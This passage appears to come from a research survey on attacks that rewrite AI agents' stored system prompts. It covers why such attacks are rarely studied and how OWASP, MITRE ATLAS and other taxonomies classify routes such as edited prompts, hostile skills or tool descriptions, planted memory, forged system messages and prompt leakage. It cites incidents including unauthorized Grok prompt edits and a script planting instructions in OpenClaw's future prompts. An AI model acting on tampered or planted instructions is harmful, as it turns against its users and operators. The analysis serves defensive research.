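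Operators' incident reports are also scarce. MITRE's February 2026 investigation of OpenClaw describes four cases, all of which came from security researchers rather than operators. MITRE also runs a database where operators can share AI incidents. The small number of public cases could mean that attacks are rare or that companies don't disclose them, and the available evidence doesn't show which. However, outsiders found the unauthorized changes to Grok and Amazon Q, so a company's silence is weak evidence that its prompt is intact.

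Researchers can test many live products without special access. Chang and colleagues built their biased shoe adviser on ChatGPT, and others installed Cursor, Copilot or OpenClaw on their own machines. Editing a prompt that another company's customers depend on is different, because those customers would receive the hostile answers. CodeWall claimed it could rewrite McKinsey's prompts but didn't report doing so.

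A company could avoid the problem by editing the prompt in a private copy of its own service and sending it dummy orders. Some may have done this without publishing the results. Difficulty getting permission therefore plausibly explains the one missing experiment, though researchers don't report this, and it is inferred from where they stopped. Lack of money is better documented as a limit, and it kept Pham and Le's tests on commercial models small.

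### Cases recorded as ordinary break-ins

Studies can also leave out attacks that rewrite a prompt because these attacks fall between software security and prompt injection research. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to language-model systems, lists attacks through known software vulnerabilities separately from attacks through prompts, although an intruder who uses SQL injection to rewrite a prompt is doing both. *IterInject* (2026), a study of indirect injection, excludes infrastructure-level compromises.

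This division is sensible for each paper, but it probably leads researchers who study prompt injection to leave the intrusion to software security. Investigators there can record the database flaw and close it without asking what the agent would have done under the new prompt. The separate categories are documented, but their effect on the amount of research is again an inference.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts attacks by who carries them out, which works better for this problem. One category is an "insider or operator" with privileged access to prompts, logs and deployment settings. The survey links this attacker to "unsafe policy changes" and recommends approval workflows, audit logs and dividing duties among several people. The unapproved edits to Grok's prompt easily fit this category. An outsider who steals an employee's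 login would have the same access but might be harder to classify.

### How public catalogues sort the attack

Earlier classifications had no obvious place for tampering with the stored prompt. *SoK* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides "prompt hacking" into jailbreaking, injection and leaking, and uses the same three classes to compare five earlier surveys. It defines injection as using untrusted input to override the original instructions. An edit to the stored prompt doesn't fit this definition neatly, because the model receives the hostile text as part of its original instructions.

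OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a top ten for language-model applications. AI Agents Global's *Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, a secondary source, reproduces the headings of the 2026 list, and only one of them, "System Prompt Leakage", mentions the system prompt. It doesn't include the entries themselves, which may discuss tampering with the system prompt.

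*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) illustrates the leakage entry with a bank's chatbot. An attacker questions the chatbot repeatedly until it reveals parts of its hidden instructions, which show how the bank handles privileged actions. The paper links the entry to CWE-200, the standard category for exposing sensitive information to someone who shouldn't have it. Its suggested remedies include cryptographic checks on the prompt's integrity, to protect against "unauthorized modification and potential leakage". Such a check can detect tampering with the prompt, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from revealing a prompt that hasn't been changed.

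MITRE ATLAS classifies the steps of an attack as techniques. None of the techniques named in MITRE's OpenClaw document refers to the system prompt, but several cover ways of changing it. The closest match for editing a stored prompt is Modify AI Agent Configuration. In the OpenClaw document, MITRE describes this technique as disabling an agent's security features and says the countermeasures are "still under investigation".

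The next table places each route under the nearest category. Except for memory, which ATLAS names, these placements are inferences from the headings and MITRE's short descriptions.

| Route | Nearest OWASP heading | Nearest ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the stored prompt | Prompt Injection | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| Ready-made prompt or altered chat template | Supply Chain | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
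| Hostile skill | Supply Chain | AI Supply Chain Compromise, or LLM Prompt Injection if the harm comes from its text |
| Hostile tool description | Supply Chain or Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection |
| Planted memory | Prompt Injection or Data and Model Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| Forged system message | Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection |

An incident can involve several techniques, so its title may not mention the system prompt. In its case study of HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, MITRE reports that a script planted hostile instructions in future system prompts, but the study's title is "Command & Control via Prompt Injection". Anyone counting attacks on system prompts would have to read each case description.
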